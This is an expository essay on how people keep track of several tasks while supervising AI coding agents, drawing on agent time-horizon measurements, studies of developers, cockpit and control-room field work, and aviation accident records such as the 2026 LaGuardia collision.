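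AI agents can now carry out much longer jobs than they could a year or two ago, so it might seem that one person can supervise many more of them. The best-known measure of job length comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They measured task length by timing people with relevant expertise. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.

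According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks behind the original time-horizon calculation took people eight hours or less, so there were too few longer tasks to measure newer models. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

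But the time horizon is based on how long a person would need, and an agent may be much faster, so a developer cannot necessarily leave it alone for 27 hours. If the agent finishes a five-hour job in 25 minutes, the developer then has to check the result and give it another task. The agent may also stop after three minutes to ask for permission. A longer time horizon shows that the agent can do harder work, but not how often it will need attention.

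The success rate is another difference. An agent that fails half the time might go wrong in the second minute and keep working for another twenty. Olsen and Goodrich described the same problem with a robot that moves steadily closer to its target while driving into a dead end, so that it appears to be making good progress but will have to turn back. The agent's performance stopped being acceptable when it made the mistake, even if nothing changed on the developer's screen.

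A longer run may also take longer to check. The developer has more changes to read, and later changes may depend on earlier decisions the developer never saw. More time has passed since the developer last thought about the goal, so memory theory predicts that it will be harder to recall. Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of checking and new instructions. The fan-out is 20/5 + 1 = 5. If a newer agent works for 60 minutes but then needs 20 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 60/20 + 1 = 4, so the developer can supervise fewer agents even though each one works alone for longer.

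Instructions can also take more effort to write. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that could work alone for a long time if its user described the world and the desired behaviour in formal logic. Writing the description might take so much effort that the user would have been better off with a less independent robot. A developer who spends an hour writing a specification for an AI agent has the same problem, and that hour should be counted as interaction time.

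Better agents could still raise the fan-out by making fewer mistakes. Let C be the time needed to check a job and give the next instructions, R the extra time the developer spends when the job has failed, and p the probability of success. The average interaction time is then

IT = C + (1 − p)R

If C is 10 minutes and R is 20, the average interaction time is 20 minutes at a 50% success rate and 12 minutes at 90%. For an agent that works for an hour at a time, the fan-out rises from 4 to 6. This assumes that the developer notices every failure. If the developer comes to trust the agent and stops checking carefully, the measured interaction time falls and the calculated fan-out rises, but more mistakes get through.

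Agents can also change what the supervisor has to keep track of. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn that agents that adapt, delegate to other agents and act in ways people cannot easily see will weaken the operator's understanding and leave less time to intervene. An agent that starts four others may count as one machine in the fan-out formula but give the supervisor five states to follow. The warning is based on a review of testing methods, not an experiment with operators. They left it to future work to find out whether people can supervise such systems, because that requires tests on people as well as on the AI.

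## Observations of people supervising parallel work

To see how people keep track of tasks at work, researchers have sat in cockpits and nuclear control rooms and, more recently, watched software developers' screens. People at work can postpone a task, do it early, pass it to a colleague or leave themselves a reminder, whereas in an experiment the researcher chooses the tasks and when to interrupt them.

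### Sixty flights from the jump seat

Airline manuals describe each phase of a flight as an orderly sequence. Before departure, each pilot performs a memorised series of checks and settings, called a flow, and the two pilots then read a checklist together to confirm the most important items. In *Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions*, Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi (2001) compared this sequence with what happened on scheduled flights and found that many different events drew pilots away from it.

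For the full study, the researchers observed 60 flights from the jump seat, a spare seat in the cockpit. They had studied the written procedures for the Boeing 737 and joined pilots' classroom and simulator training at two airlines, so they could tell when events differed from the expected sequence. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) published their account of taxiing, with a diagram that shows the manuals' sequence in grey beneath the extra demands they had seen.

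They distinguished four kinds of disruption. The examples here are illustrations, not particular events from the study.

| Disruption | Example while taxiing | What the crew must remember |
|---|---|---|
| An interruption or distraction | A controller calls while the crew are reading a checklist | The last item they completed |
| A step that cannot happen in its usual place | Because of slush on the taxiway, the crew leave the flaps up until they are near the runway | To extend the flaps later |
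| An unexpected new task | A controller assigns a different runway, so a pilot has to reprogram the flight computer | Which earlier preparations the change affects |
| Several tasks at the same time | A pilot enters data while listening to the radio and following the taxi route | To keep returning to each task |

Crews dealt with these disruptions by postponing some steps and switching back and forth between others. This is often the only sensible response, but it makes the steps harder to remember. If pilots normally set the flaps straight after starting the engines, the engine start becomes, with practice, a cue to set them. A crew that delays the flaps because of slush has already passed that cue, and may have no equally familiar one near the runway.

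Even so, the crews nearly always coped. Serious omissions could still happen occasionally, because 60 flights are too few to reveal a rare one. If crews forgot something serious on one flight in 10,000, a sample of 60 would have only a 0.6% chance of including such a flight, but an airline with 1,000 flights a day would have one about every ten days. Even if the observers had seen no serious omissions, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 5% of flights.

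Airlines also rely on later checks to catch what a pilot forgets. Suppose crews forget the flaps once in 1,000 flights and the checklist catches 99% of those omissions. Crews would then begin one takeoff in 100,000 with the flaps up. But a radio call that makes a crew forget the flaps may also interrupt the checklist. If the checklist catches only half of the omissions, the rate rises to one in 2,000, fifty times as high. Adams and Pew traced the Detroit crash to an interrupted checklist.

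Past success may also lead people to rely too much on memory. A pilot who has remembered hundreds of postponed actions without a reminder has good reason to think that memory is enough, and may not use a reminder when one is needed.

An observer in the jump seat can see when a pilot skips a step, but not what the pilot has in mind. If a pilot forgets an action but happens to notice the switch in time, the observer may record an ordinary delay. Pilots are probably also more careful with a researcher sitting behind them. The study is therefore much better evidence of what crews have to handle, and how they handle it, than of how often they forget.

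### How a crew and its equipment share the record

An airline pilot does not have to keep the whole record in memory. Brian Hazlehurst's *The Cockpit as Multiple Activity System* (2003) uses a computer model to study how a cockpit team works. It belongs to research on distributed cognition, which treats people and their tools as one system that stores and processes information.

For the flaps, for example, the checklist holds the order of the steps, and the position of the lever shows whether anyone has set the flaps. One pilot reads out the item and the other looks at the lever and answers, so both have a chance to notice a mistake. Instruments can also hold part of the record. On many older airliners, pilots slide small markers around the rim of the airspeed dial before landing so they can compare the needle with a marker instead of remembering a number.

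Each of these stores only part of the record. A paper checklist gives the order of the tasks but does not show how far the crew have got. The flap lever shows how the flaps are set but not what the crew intend, so it looks the same whether they have postponed setting the flaps or forgotten to. The crew have to remember their intention themselves. If the captain says aloud that they will set the flaps at the runway, either pilot can remember it later.

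A second pilot provides less protection against forgetting than an independent memory would. Both pilots hear the same radio calls and deal with the same change of runway, so they are likely to forget on the same occasions. If their chances of forgetting the flaps were independent and each 1 in 100, both would forget only once in 10,000 times. Hazlehurst's approach explains how a crew can remember more than either pilot does, but such a model cannot show how often real crews lose track.

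The developer with three AI agents has more written records than a pilot but usually works alone. Each agent's window contains its instructions and work history. None of the windows shows that the developer means to turn the nightly backup on again, and no colleague has heard the developer mention it.

### What nuclear operators choose to watch

*There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns, 2000) reports a field study of operators at two plants with different control-room displays. The study tested the common assumption that a nuclear control room is quiet during normal operation and that the main difficulty is staying alert. Emilie Roth, a researcher at Westinghouse, described this assumption in a talk about the study, *Finishing the Interface Design*.

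They found that the operators struggled most with picking out the changes that mattered from the many that did not. A large plant always has some equipment under test or repair, and this work sets off alarms and produces unusual readings. A low-flow alarm is expected from a pump that technicians have just shut down, but the same alarm from the pump next to it could be the first sign of a fault.

An alarm can signal that something has changed, but not whether operators should have expected it, so they need an up-to-date record of the work in progress to interpret it. Operators decided what to watch partly from alarms and partly from what they already knew, such as which equipment had recently given trouble and what the previous shift had told them. This knowledge is part of what Bainbridge called working storage.

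The operators also altered the control room to make monitoring easier. If a measurement needed closer attention than usual, an operator might leave its chart recorder's door open so that it stood out from the row of identical closed doors. Operators also adjusted alarm limits to create signals that the designers had not provided. For example, an operator filling a tank can set an alarm for the level at which the flow must stop, instead of repeatedly checking the gauge.

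Roth called this "finishing the interface design". In terms of memory theory, the open door gives a visible cue to an intention that had none, and its position shows which measurement the operator meant. But the door doesn't show why the measurement matters, so an operator on the next shift might close it without knowing that anyone had left it open on purpose. Operators also have to close the doors once the reason has passed, or an open door no longer works as a reminder.

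Mumaw and colleagues found much the same difficulties and strategies at both plants, so one awkward display probably does not explain them. But the operators may have made reminders for only some of the things they needed to remember, and an observer would not see a reminder that was never made, such as a recorder door that an operator forgot to open.

### Developers watching, waiting and checking

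In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers using their own AI agents on their own projects. Each developer worked for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then drew a diagram of how they had supervised the work.

The researchers began with Sheridan's five-step cycle of supervision. They ended with seven stages, partly because developers distinguished between three activities that the older cycle combines or leaves out:

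- **Monitoring** is following an agent while it works, for example by reading its reasoning and watching which files it changes.
- **Waiting** is leaving the agent to work while doing something else.
- **Reviewing** is checking the finished result, often several times and in different ways.

Developers alternated between monitoring and waiting during a single job. One described reading the agent's output for a while, leaving to do something else, and stopping the agent if something seemed badly wrong when they returned. Unlike continuous monitoring, this leaves gaps in the developer's memory of the job, so they have to work out what happened while they were away.

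People also begin supervising jobs in parallel while they wait. Some developers used the time to plan and start another job, while others did unrelated work or watched YouTube. Park and colleagues do not report how many of the 19 participants ran agents in parallel. One participant's usual setup had two separate agents, and two others used software for managing agents, but this does not show that any of them had several jobs in progress during the session.

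The researchers then analysed 102 Reddit threads containing 12,912 comments. Some developers described records similar to the nuclear operators' reminders. One used a command that saved the current activity and next steps to a file before a break and read them back afterwards. This is close to what Altmann and Trafton's theory supports, because the developer thinks about the next step before leaving and sees the same words on returning. Another developer periodically rewrote a risky piece of code by hand, "just to keep the map in my head".

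Other developers used additional agents for part of the supervision. One had agents watch for other agents that had stopped making progress, and another built a relay that passed messages between two agents and froze if anything unusual happened. These arrangements reduce the need to look at each agent, but a lack of warnings can mean either that the work is going well or that the watching agent has stopped.

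The discussions are good evidence that developers use these methods, but not that the methods work. People are more likely to describe a system they are proud of than one they abandoned, and the researchers chose the threads with the most passages about supervision. In the observed sessions, participants brought tasks they could finish in about 40 minutes, so few would have had to remember a postponed action for hours. Thinking aloud also cannot reveal forgotten actions, because people don't mention what they have forgotten.

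### Finishing the work without being able to explain it

Park and colleagues described how developers organise supervision but did not measure how well they kept track. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) came closer to measuring this by comparing ten experienced developers' actions with what they could explain afterwards.

The developers used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, to add features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines of code. They had up to two hours and 15 minutes for six tasks, and 136 automatic tests checked whether the features worked. After each task, the researchers asked them to explain their approach and how the new code worked. Scores for the first two tasks, which everyone reached, ran from 0 to 14.

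Eight of the developers were either in the upper half for both tests passed and understanding or in the lower half for both. Of the other two, one passed 112 tests but scored 0 for understanding, and told the researchers, "I didn't really look at any files." The other passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for understanding.

The five developers with the highest understanding scores spent about 27% of the session watching the agent work, compared with 11% for the other five. Excluding one developer who watched for nearly 40% of the session, the difference is still about 13 percentage points. The top scorers did not understand the code better by reading more of it, since four of the five had the code open for an average of only 1.5% of the session.

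This suggests that watching the work as it happens helps a supervisor build an accurate record, as it does when people do the work themselves. But the evidence is weak. The pattern could be chance, since there were only ten people, or developers who already understood the application may have found the agent easier to follow. The recordings also show only what was on the screen, not where anyone was looking.

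If watching helps people understand an agent's work, the time it takes limits how many agents one person can understand. Someone who watched three agents as closely as the better-informed group watched one would spend about 82% of the time watching. The developer who watched for 38% of the session understood the code but passed few tests, so close attention did not guarantee quick progress.

Asking an agent to check its own work did not replace the developer's own review. The five developers with low understanding scores asked for these checks in 21.9% of their instructions, compared with 15.2% for the others. They may have asked more often because they understood less. Either way, a developer who reads that the tests have passed learns the state of the job but not what the agent changed to reach it.

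The two studies recorded different parts of the supervisor's work:

| | Park and colleagues | Qiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | What developers followed while agents worked | Time spent watching, and explanations afterwards |
| Switching | Moves between watching an agent and doing something else | New chats and changes of Copilot mode, but not switches between parallel jobs |
| Checking | How developers reviewed results and corrected them | Time spent testing and reviewing, and requests for the agent to check |
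| Participants running agents in parallel | No count reported | Not measured, and all participants did the tasks in a fixed order |

Neither study can therefore show whether developers lose track more often with several agents than with one. The interviews for *ParallelPilot* do concern parallel work, but the researchers deliberately chose 14 developers who regularly work that way, so the interviews cannot show how common parallel work is.

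An earlier study, *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), combined 13 field observations with a survey of 99 developers. It found that experienced developers tried to stay in control by planning before they let an agent write code and validating everything it produced. They considered agents suitable for straightforward, well-described tasks but not for complex ones, though newer agents may have changed their view.

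Even developers who review code carefully may not have a complete record of what their agents did. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one kind of agent action without looking closely. For example, an agent might ask for permission to run a command that pauses the nightly backup, which may leave nothing in the code for the developer to find later. A developer who approved the command without reading it would never have known that the backup was paused, which is different from forgetting it.

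### How many agents people run at once

Usage records are better than interviews for estimating how common parallel work is. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) recorded the largest number of agents each person had working at once on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, during the week before June 11, 2026.

Among people with accounts through an organisation, 67.4% never had two agents working at once, compared with 63.9% of people with individual accounts. Most of the others reached only two, so fewer than one in five in either group ever had three agents working at once. At OpenAI itself, only 10.7% kept to one agent at a time, and 28.6% reached five or more.

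OpenAI's staff may be an early example of how others will work, but they are not typical, because the company had encouraged them to use Codex across their work and given them training. Usage was also rising quickly, so the June figures may already be too low.

The count of concurrent agents differs from the number of jobs a person has to remember. Two agents count as concurrent if their work overlaps for more than 30 seconds, so someone who briefly had five agents working on Tuesday is in the top group for the week. An agent that has stopped to ask a question doesn't count as working. The developer with three jobs would therefore count as having two agents at 10:30, when the search repair is waiting for an answer. This means the count leaves out suspended tasks, which are among the easiest to forget.

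Total running time is also hard to interpret. OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work on an average day, while the median employee ran 2.5 hours on June 11. A total of 71 hours could mean three agents working around the clock, in which case the person must catch up each morning on the night's work. It could also mean nine agents working during an eight-hour day, in which case the person must keep track of all nine at once.

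Surveys show that the use of agents has spread quickly. *Agents on a leash* (2026), from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, reports that 59% of respondents used agents at work, up from 31% in the company's 2025 survey. The 2026 survey was smaller, so the two samples may differ. Daily use was more common for setups with several specialised agents (85%) than for a single agent (54%). People may add agents as they use them more, or only enthusiasts may go to the trouble of setting up several.

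### The strain people report

Many of the developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* found supervision mentally demanding even though agents had reduced their workload. The researchers note that developers may need to understand changes across files and sessions, which is close to mental bookkeeping. But someone supervising one agent on a large project could find this as demanding as someone supervising six.

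The sample is also less reliable than its size suggests. The researchers received 583 submissions and kept 203, after removing duplicates, responses that failed attention checks, suspiciously fast responses and a few from bots. The screening was reasonable, but the number of rejected responses shows how difficult it has become to survey developers online. The researchers recruited through social media and a paid survey site and did not intend the sample to represent all developers.

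In a second survey, from the case study *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 51% of technical staff who used agents said agents had lowered their cognitive load and 31% said agents had raised it.

In the same survey, changes in cognitive load were almost unrelated to the number of hours people thought they had saved (a correlation of 0.11, compared with 0.57 between hours saved and overall productivity). One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired." An employer who looks only at time saved would therefore learn very little about whether staff find their work harder to follow.

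Some of the extra load may come from work that people do only because they have an agent. Of 44 descriptions of such work, 36% involved an unfamiliar codebase, programming language or subject. A developer doing unfamiliar work has more separate facts to keep track of and less knowledge to connect them.

Colleagues also take on some of the checking. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 55% of the 299 people who answered the question said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. A colleague who receives such work did not see the agent's instructions or watch it run, and has to work out from the result what the agent was asked to do and what it did.

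## What accident and incident records show

Serious mistakes are too rare for an observer in a cockpit or control room to see many, so researchers also study reports written afterward. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, and NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), where pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own errors and near misses.

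### Which actions pilots forget

Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes took a 20% sample of the reports that airline pilots sent to ASRS over twelve months and looked for memory errors of any type. They found 75 reports with enough detail to identify a memory failure clearly. Dismukes's *Prospective Memory in Aviation and Everyday Settings* reports that in 74 of these the pilot had forgotten to carry out an intended action, and that the other involved a failure to recall information.

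Pilots may be more likely to report forgotten actions than forgotten facts, so the 74-to-1 ratio in the reports doesn't show how much more often they forget actions. Sending a report protects the pilot from prosecution for the error, so pilots have most reason to report errors that could get them into trouble. Flying through an assigned altitude is more likely to do that than forgetting a radio frequency and looking it up. If pilots were 74 times as likely to report a forgotten action as a forgotten fact, the ratio would mean that they forget both equally often. Dismukes concludes only that forgotten actions are more frequent, more consequential or more memorable.

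Accident files show that they can certainly be consequential. Dismukes counted 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 in which crew error was a cause or a contributing factor. In five of them, the omission of a normal step played a central role:

| Forgotten step | Accidents | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the flaps and slats, which add lift, for takeoff | 2 | The aircraft could not climb properly |
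| Setting the hydraulic pumps to high before landing | 1 | The landing gear did not extend |
| Turning on the heating for the airspeed sensors | 1 | The crew saw false airspeeds during takeoff |
| Arming the spoilers, which help an aircraft stop after touchdown | 1 | With other errors and a wet runway, the aircraft did not stop in time |

Highly experienced pilots forgot steps they had carried out thousands of times. Practice does little to prevent such lapses when a step's usual cue is missing, as when pilots postpone setting the flaps because of slush.

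One airline captain, for example, landed a private plane with its wheels up. The captain habitually lowered them when the runway passed under the wing, which happens when a pilot flies alongside the runway before turning to land. This time the captain made a rare straight-in approach, so the runway never passed under the wing. The captain had neither been interrupted nor decided to postpone anything.

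Habit can also lead people to take the wrong action. For example, a controller might tell a crew to turn to a heading of 330 degrees after leaving an airport where they have always turned left to 300. The crew has to remember the exception while familiar cues prompt the usual turn. The students who pressed H instead of the arrow key in the air traffic simulator had the same problem, but they hadn't spent years practicing the usual response.

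After an interruption, pilots commonly go on to the next task without finishing the interrupted one. Dismukes suggests that they may mistake the memory of starting a task, or of finishing it on earlier flights, for the memory of finishing it on the current flight. Dismukes acknowledges that this is speculation. If it is right, some pilots who seem to have forgotten a task actually believe they finished it, so they would see no reason to check.

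The crash of a Boeing 727 at Dallas-Fort Worth in August 1988, one of the two flap accidents, shows how several defences can fail together. While waiting in a long queue for the runway, the crew shut down an engine to save fuel. They restarted it when they were fourth in line, and were going through the checklist when the controller unexpectedly sent them to the front. Thirty seconds later the controller cleared them for takeoff. The flight engineer read out the flaps item, and the first officer quickly replied that they were correctly set, although nobody had set them. A warning should have sounded when the crew advanced the throttles, but the warning system had a mechanical fault. The aircraft left the ground, stalled and crashed, killing 14 people.

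The first officer's reply suggests that a pilot can answer a checklist out of habit, so the checklist may have the same weakness as the step it protects. In all five accidents, neither the other pilot nor the checklist caught the omission. This is largely a result of how the cases were chosen, because when a checklist catches an omission, the flight continues and no investigator hears about it. The five accidents show that these checks can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

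### A wider count of task-management errors

Chou, Madhavan and Funk (1996) counted a broader class of error. By their definition, as given in Oregon State University's *Cockpit Task Management* (1997), a crew makes a task-management error if it starts or ends a task too early, too late, for the wrong reasons or not at all, or gives the task too high or too low a priority. The researchers looked for these errors in NTSB reports on 324 accidents between 1960 and 1989 and in 470 ASRS incident reports.

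| | Accident reports (324) | Incident reports (470) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with at least one error | 76 (23%) | 231 (49%) |
| Errors in starting a task | 35 | 145 |
| Errors in setting priorities | 24 | 122 |
| Errors in ending a task | 21 | 82 |

The incident counts are approximate. For two of the three types of error, the published number of incidents is slightly higher than the number of errors, which is impossible if each of those incidents involved at least one such error.

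Errors in starting a task included beginning a descent early and failing to tune a radio. Weather and watching for other aircraft also distracted crews, and some flew through the altitude where they should have levelled off.

The 23% may be little more than the share of accidents with no obvious cause outside the crew's control. The researchers first removed accidents that obviously had other causes, such as bad weather or mechanical failure, and then found a task-management error in all 76 that remained. They may have been right each time, but almost any mistake by a crew involves doing something too early, too late or not at all, and so could count as a task-management error.

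The 49% depends on which incidents the researchers chose. They began with 99 reports of engine emergencies in flight, 19% of which contained an error, and 205 reports of crews flying a working aircraft towards the ground, 54% of which contained one. Partly because the second percentage was so high, they then asked for 243 more reports about the phases of flight near an airport. If they had asked for more reports of engine emergencies instead, the overall percentage would probably have been lower.

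Many of these errors also had causes other than losing track of a task. A crew that starts its descent early may have remembered every task but misjudged the distance. The researchers looked for words such as "forgot" and "memory lapse" in the pilots' accounts, but where an account was unclear, they inferred the error from their knowledge of standard procedures. Oregon State University also notes that a late start may really be a priority error, because a crew absorbed in one task gets to the next one late. An accurate task list would not help a crew that knew about the second task but wrongly judged that it could wait.

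Neither analysis gives the share of accidents that happen because someone lost track of a task. Nowinski and colleagues selected clear memory failures and classified them by type, while Chou and colleagues counted how many accidents and incidents involved poor task management.

### Two clearances for the same runway

Records of individual accidents give more detail about what a person had to remember. An airport tower controller directs pilots and drivers rather than machines, but must also keep track of which instruction each one has received and needs next.

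On 1 February 1991, a controller at Los Angeles told a small commuter plane, Skywest flight 5569, to move onto a runway and wait for permission to take off. Another aircraft had to cross the runway further along, but its crew had left the tower's radio frequency by mistake, so she could not clear it to cross until they came back. Sixty-nine seconds after her instruction to the Skywest plane, she cleared a USAir Boeing 737 to land on the same runway. The 737 hit the smaller plane about a minute later, and 34 people died. These times come from the NTSB's *Runway Collision of USAir Flight 1493, Boeing 737 and Skywest Flight 5569* (1991).

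The controller forgot to clear the Skywest plane for takeoff, which Dismukes and Nowinski treat as a failure of prospective memory. They add that she could almost certainly have described her plan if asked. Other controllers considered her workload moderate, so she was probably not overloaded.

The details fit this explanation. The Skywest crew acknowledged the instruction to wait and made no further recorded call, so nothing on the radio reminded the controller of them. Their plane was a Metroliner, and she dealt with at least three other Metroliners in the same few minutes. Interference among similar aircraft could have made it harder to remember which one was still on the runway, though this is an inference from the laboratory work.

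Fifteen seconds after she gave the landing clearance, another crew reported that they were ready to take off, and she did not have their flight progress strip, a slip of paper that holds a flight's details. Someone had misfiled it at another position. This further distraction came too late to explain the clearance, but the search for the strip may help explain why she did not notice her mistake in the minute that remained. It also shows that an external record adds to the supervisor's work when part of it goes missing.

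The NTSB, however, blamed the tower's management for failing to provide the backup that national standards required, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, for inadequate direction and oversight. In its view, the probable cause was these failures, which created the conditions in which the controller lost awareness of the traffic. This is compatible with the memory explanation, because the controller could have made the mistake by forgetting, and it could have gone uncorrected because there was no backup.

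The two accounts disagree about the visibility. Dismukes and Nowinski say that haze and glare made it poor at twilight. The NTSB cites a weather observation of 15 miles' visibility, taken after the accident, and puts sunset 44 minutes before the collision. The difference matters because a controller who cannot see the runway clearly has to rely more on memory. Even on a clear night, a small plane may be hard to pick out among runway lights, and the NTSB examined the visibility of aircraft as one of the safety issues.

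The collision at New York's LaGuardia Airport on 22 March 2026 followed a similar pattern. A regional jet flying for Air Canada hit a fire truck while landing, and both pilots died. Several minutes earlier, another aircraft had declared an emergency at a terminal. One of the two controllers in the tower was coordinating the response, so the other, who was responsible for the runways, also gave instructions on the ground traffic frequency. Seven vehicles on their way to the emergency needed to cross the runway. The times and distances below come from the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026).

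| Time (p.m.) | Event | Jet's distance from the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 11:35:07 | The controller clears the jet to land | About 5 miles from the runway |
| 11:35:47 | The lead vehicle calls the tower, but another transmission obscures the call | 3.7 nautical miles |
| 11:36:21 | The lead vehicle calls again | 2.3 nautical miles |
| 11:36:44 | The controller asks which vehicle needs to cross | 1.5 nautical miles |
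| 11:36:51 | Red warning lights come on at the crossing | 1.2 nautical miles |
| 11:37:04 | The controller clears the vehicles to cross | 4,400 feet |
| 11:37:12 | The controller tells the fire truck to stop | 2,550 feet |
| 11:37:22 | The fire truck enters the runway | 400 feet |

The collision happened about two seconds after the last entry. The jet was a quarter of a mile away when the controller cleared the vehicles to cross, according to the NTSB and some news accounts. That figure appears to be the distance to the start of the runway, and the crossing was further along the runway.

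The controller gave the conflicting clearance 117 seconds after clearing the jet to land, and began trying to reverse it eight seconds later. The quick correction suggests that the controller could still recall or see the jet, much as Dismukes and Nowinski believed that the Los Angeles controller could have described her plan. But it does not show what went wrong at 11:37:04. The controller may have forgotten the landing clearance, remembered it but thought the jet was further away, or confused the jet with another aircraft that had landed on the same runway and passed the crossing at about 11:35:47.

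The tower recordings don't show whether a controller forgot the jet, misjudged its distance or confused it with another aircraft. Eighteen minutes after the collision, the controller told a pilot, "We were dealing with an emergency earlier. I messed up," according to KSL's *2 air traffic controllers left work early the night of crash*, which carries a CNN report.

If the LaGuardia controller did forget, the forgotten task was slightly different from the one at Los Angeles. The Los Angeles controller still had to act, because the Skywest plane was waiting for permission to take off. At LaGuardia, the jet already had its clearance, and the controller only had to keep the runway clear until it had passed. The controller needed to remember this when the vehicles asked to cross, but their request was more likely to be a reminder of the emergency than of the jet.

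The gaps between the conflicting clearances, 69 and 117 seconds, are close to the delays researchers have tested. The longest delay in the 2019 air traffic simulator experiment was also 117 seconds. Laboratory evidence therefore applies more directly to these accidents than to the developer's paused backup, although both controllers had far more experience than the students.

### Warnings and backup at LaGuardia

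Several sources of information could have exposed the mistake. The jet's cockpit voice recorder shows that the clearance for the vehicles to cross reached the pilots' radio about 20 seconds before the collision. The red lights at the crossing stayed on until the fire truck had almost reached the runway. A tablet in the truck could show nearby aircraft but could not warn of a collision.

A member of the truck's crew heard the instruction "stop stop stop" on the radio but did not know who it was for until they heard the words "Truck 1". This fits well with Miyata and Norman's distinction between signalling and describing. The first words signalled danger but did not identify who was in danger, and the truck was accelerating towards the runway while its crew worked out who the instruction was for.

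The tower also had a surface surveillance system that combines radar with other signals and can warn of a collision. None of the seven vehicles carried a transponder to identify it to the system. The vehicles were close together, and the system could not track them reliably. The display showed two targets instead of seven, and the system gave no alert.

Shipkowski (2026) reports that the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey has since said it will fit transponders to fire trucks and other rescue vehicles at the region's three major airports. The FAA is spending $16.5 million on transponders for its own airport vehicles and has encouraged airports to do the same.

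Transponders might have made the accident less likely, but they probably would not have prevented the mistaken clearance. The vehicles were standing still when the controller gave it, so there was probably no collision for the system to predict. The fire truck began to move at 11:37:07, five seconds before the first instruction to stop, and was still about 410 feet from the runway at 11:37:11. An alert in those five seconds could have been valuable. But the controller would still have needed to remember the jet or check where it was to avoid giving the clearance.

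In August 2026, *FAA Moves To Fire LaGuardia Controllers* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the FAA was moving to fire two other controllers who had left about an hour before their shifts ended on the night of the accident. The two who remained were the normal number for the overnight shift. Another controller might have taken over one of the frequencies, but as Ryan points out, the disciplinary action does not show that the early departures contributed to the accident. According to ABC News' *FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision* (2026), it was not uncommon for controllers to leave early, as many worked six days a week because of staff shortages.

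At that time, the NTSB had not determined whether staffing, workload or the early departures played a role. KSL reported in late August that a final report was unlikely for another six months, and none had appeared by early December 2026. The collision is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed example of a supervisor losing track.

### A backlog across a fleet of robotaxis

A fleet can also come to a halt when no one has forgotten anything. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. That evening, many of the cars sent these requests at about the same time.

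Waymo said its cars passed through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the existing congestion. Waymo suspended its service during the outage.

This was a failure of supervision across the fleet, because operators had to answer quickly and could not keep up. It is not evidence that an individual operator lost track. In its account, Waymo does not describe anyone forgetting a car, answering the wrong request or believing that a stopped car was moving. Even an operator with a perfect memory would have had more requests than they could answer in time. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, by contrast, most of the waiting occurred because people had not noticed that a drone needed attention.

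The remedies also differ. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but not how much operators have to remember about each one. A reminder system would give operators less to remember without reducing the number of requests, and it could have made the backlog worse if operators had spent time on the reminders.

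An operator could still have lost track of a request during the backlog. To find out, an investigator would need a log showing which operator opened each request, whether they left it for another and whether they came back. A count of stalled cars would not be enough, because a car waiting in a queue looks the same from the street as one an operator has forgotten.

### Why the missed item looks obvious afterwards

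Woods and Cook, who co-wrote *Behind Human Error*, warn that people who know how an event ended overestimate how easily anyone could have foreseen it, an error called hindsight bias. Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge the quality of a decision. In a 1991 experiment by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 112 anaesthetists judged the care in medical cases. Some read versions that differed only in the severity of the injury. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the proportion of "appropriate" ratings for care fell by 31 percentage points.

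The LaGuardia table above encourages the same bias. It covers only one jet and one group of vehicles, with their clearances a few lines apart, and leaves out the other aircraft the controller was directing on two frequencies. In the eight seconds between clearing the vehicles to cross and telling the truck to stop, the controller also gave another plane a taxiing instruction. The controller had to pick out the two clearances that mattered while directing this other traffic, without the hindsight that a reader of the table has.

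Woods and Cook reconstruct what the person knew, what they were trying to do and what else needed their attention, then ask why their action made sense at the time. For Los Angeles, that means asking what could have reminded the controller of a silent plane on a dark runway, rather than how anyone could forget a plane. But a skilled investigator can find a sympathetic explanation for almost any action, and a plausible account of someone's thinking may still be wrong. As with the crashes at Bangalore and Strasbourg, there is much better evidence of what people said and did than of what they believed.

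Accident files also leave out successful days. Suppose investigators find that an interruption came shortly before the mistake in half of a group of accidents. Whether interruptions are dangerous depends on how common they are on ordinary flights. If a is the share of accidents with an interruption and b is the share of ordinary flights with one, then for rare accidents

relative risk ≈ [a/(1 − a)] / [b/(1 − b)]

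If a is one half, the numerator is 1. If one ordinary flight in five has such an interruption, the denominator is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so interrupted flights have four times the risk of the others. If four in five do, the denominator is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and interrupted flights have a quarter of the risk. Accident files provide a but not b, and the jump-seat observations suggest that b is substantial.

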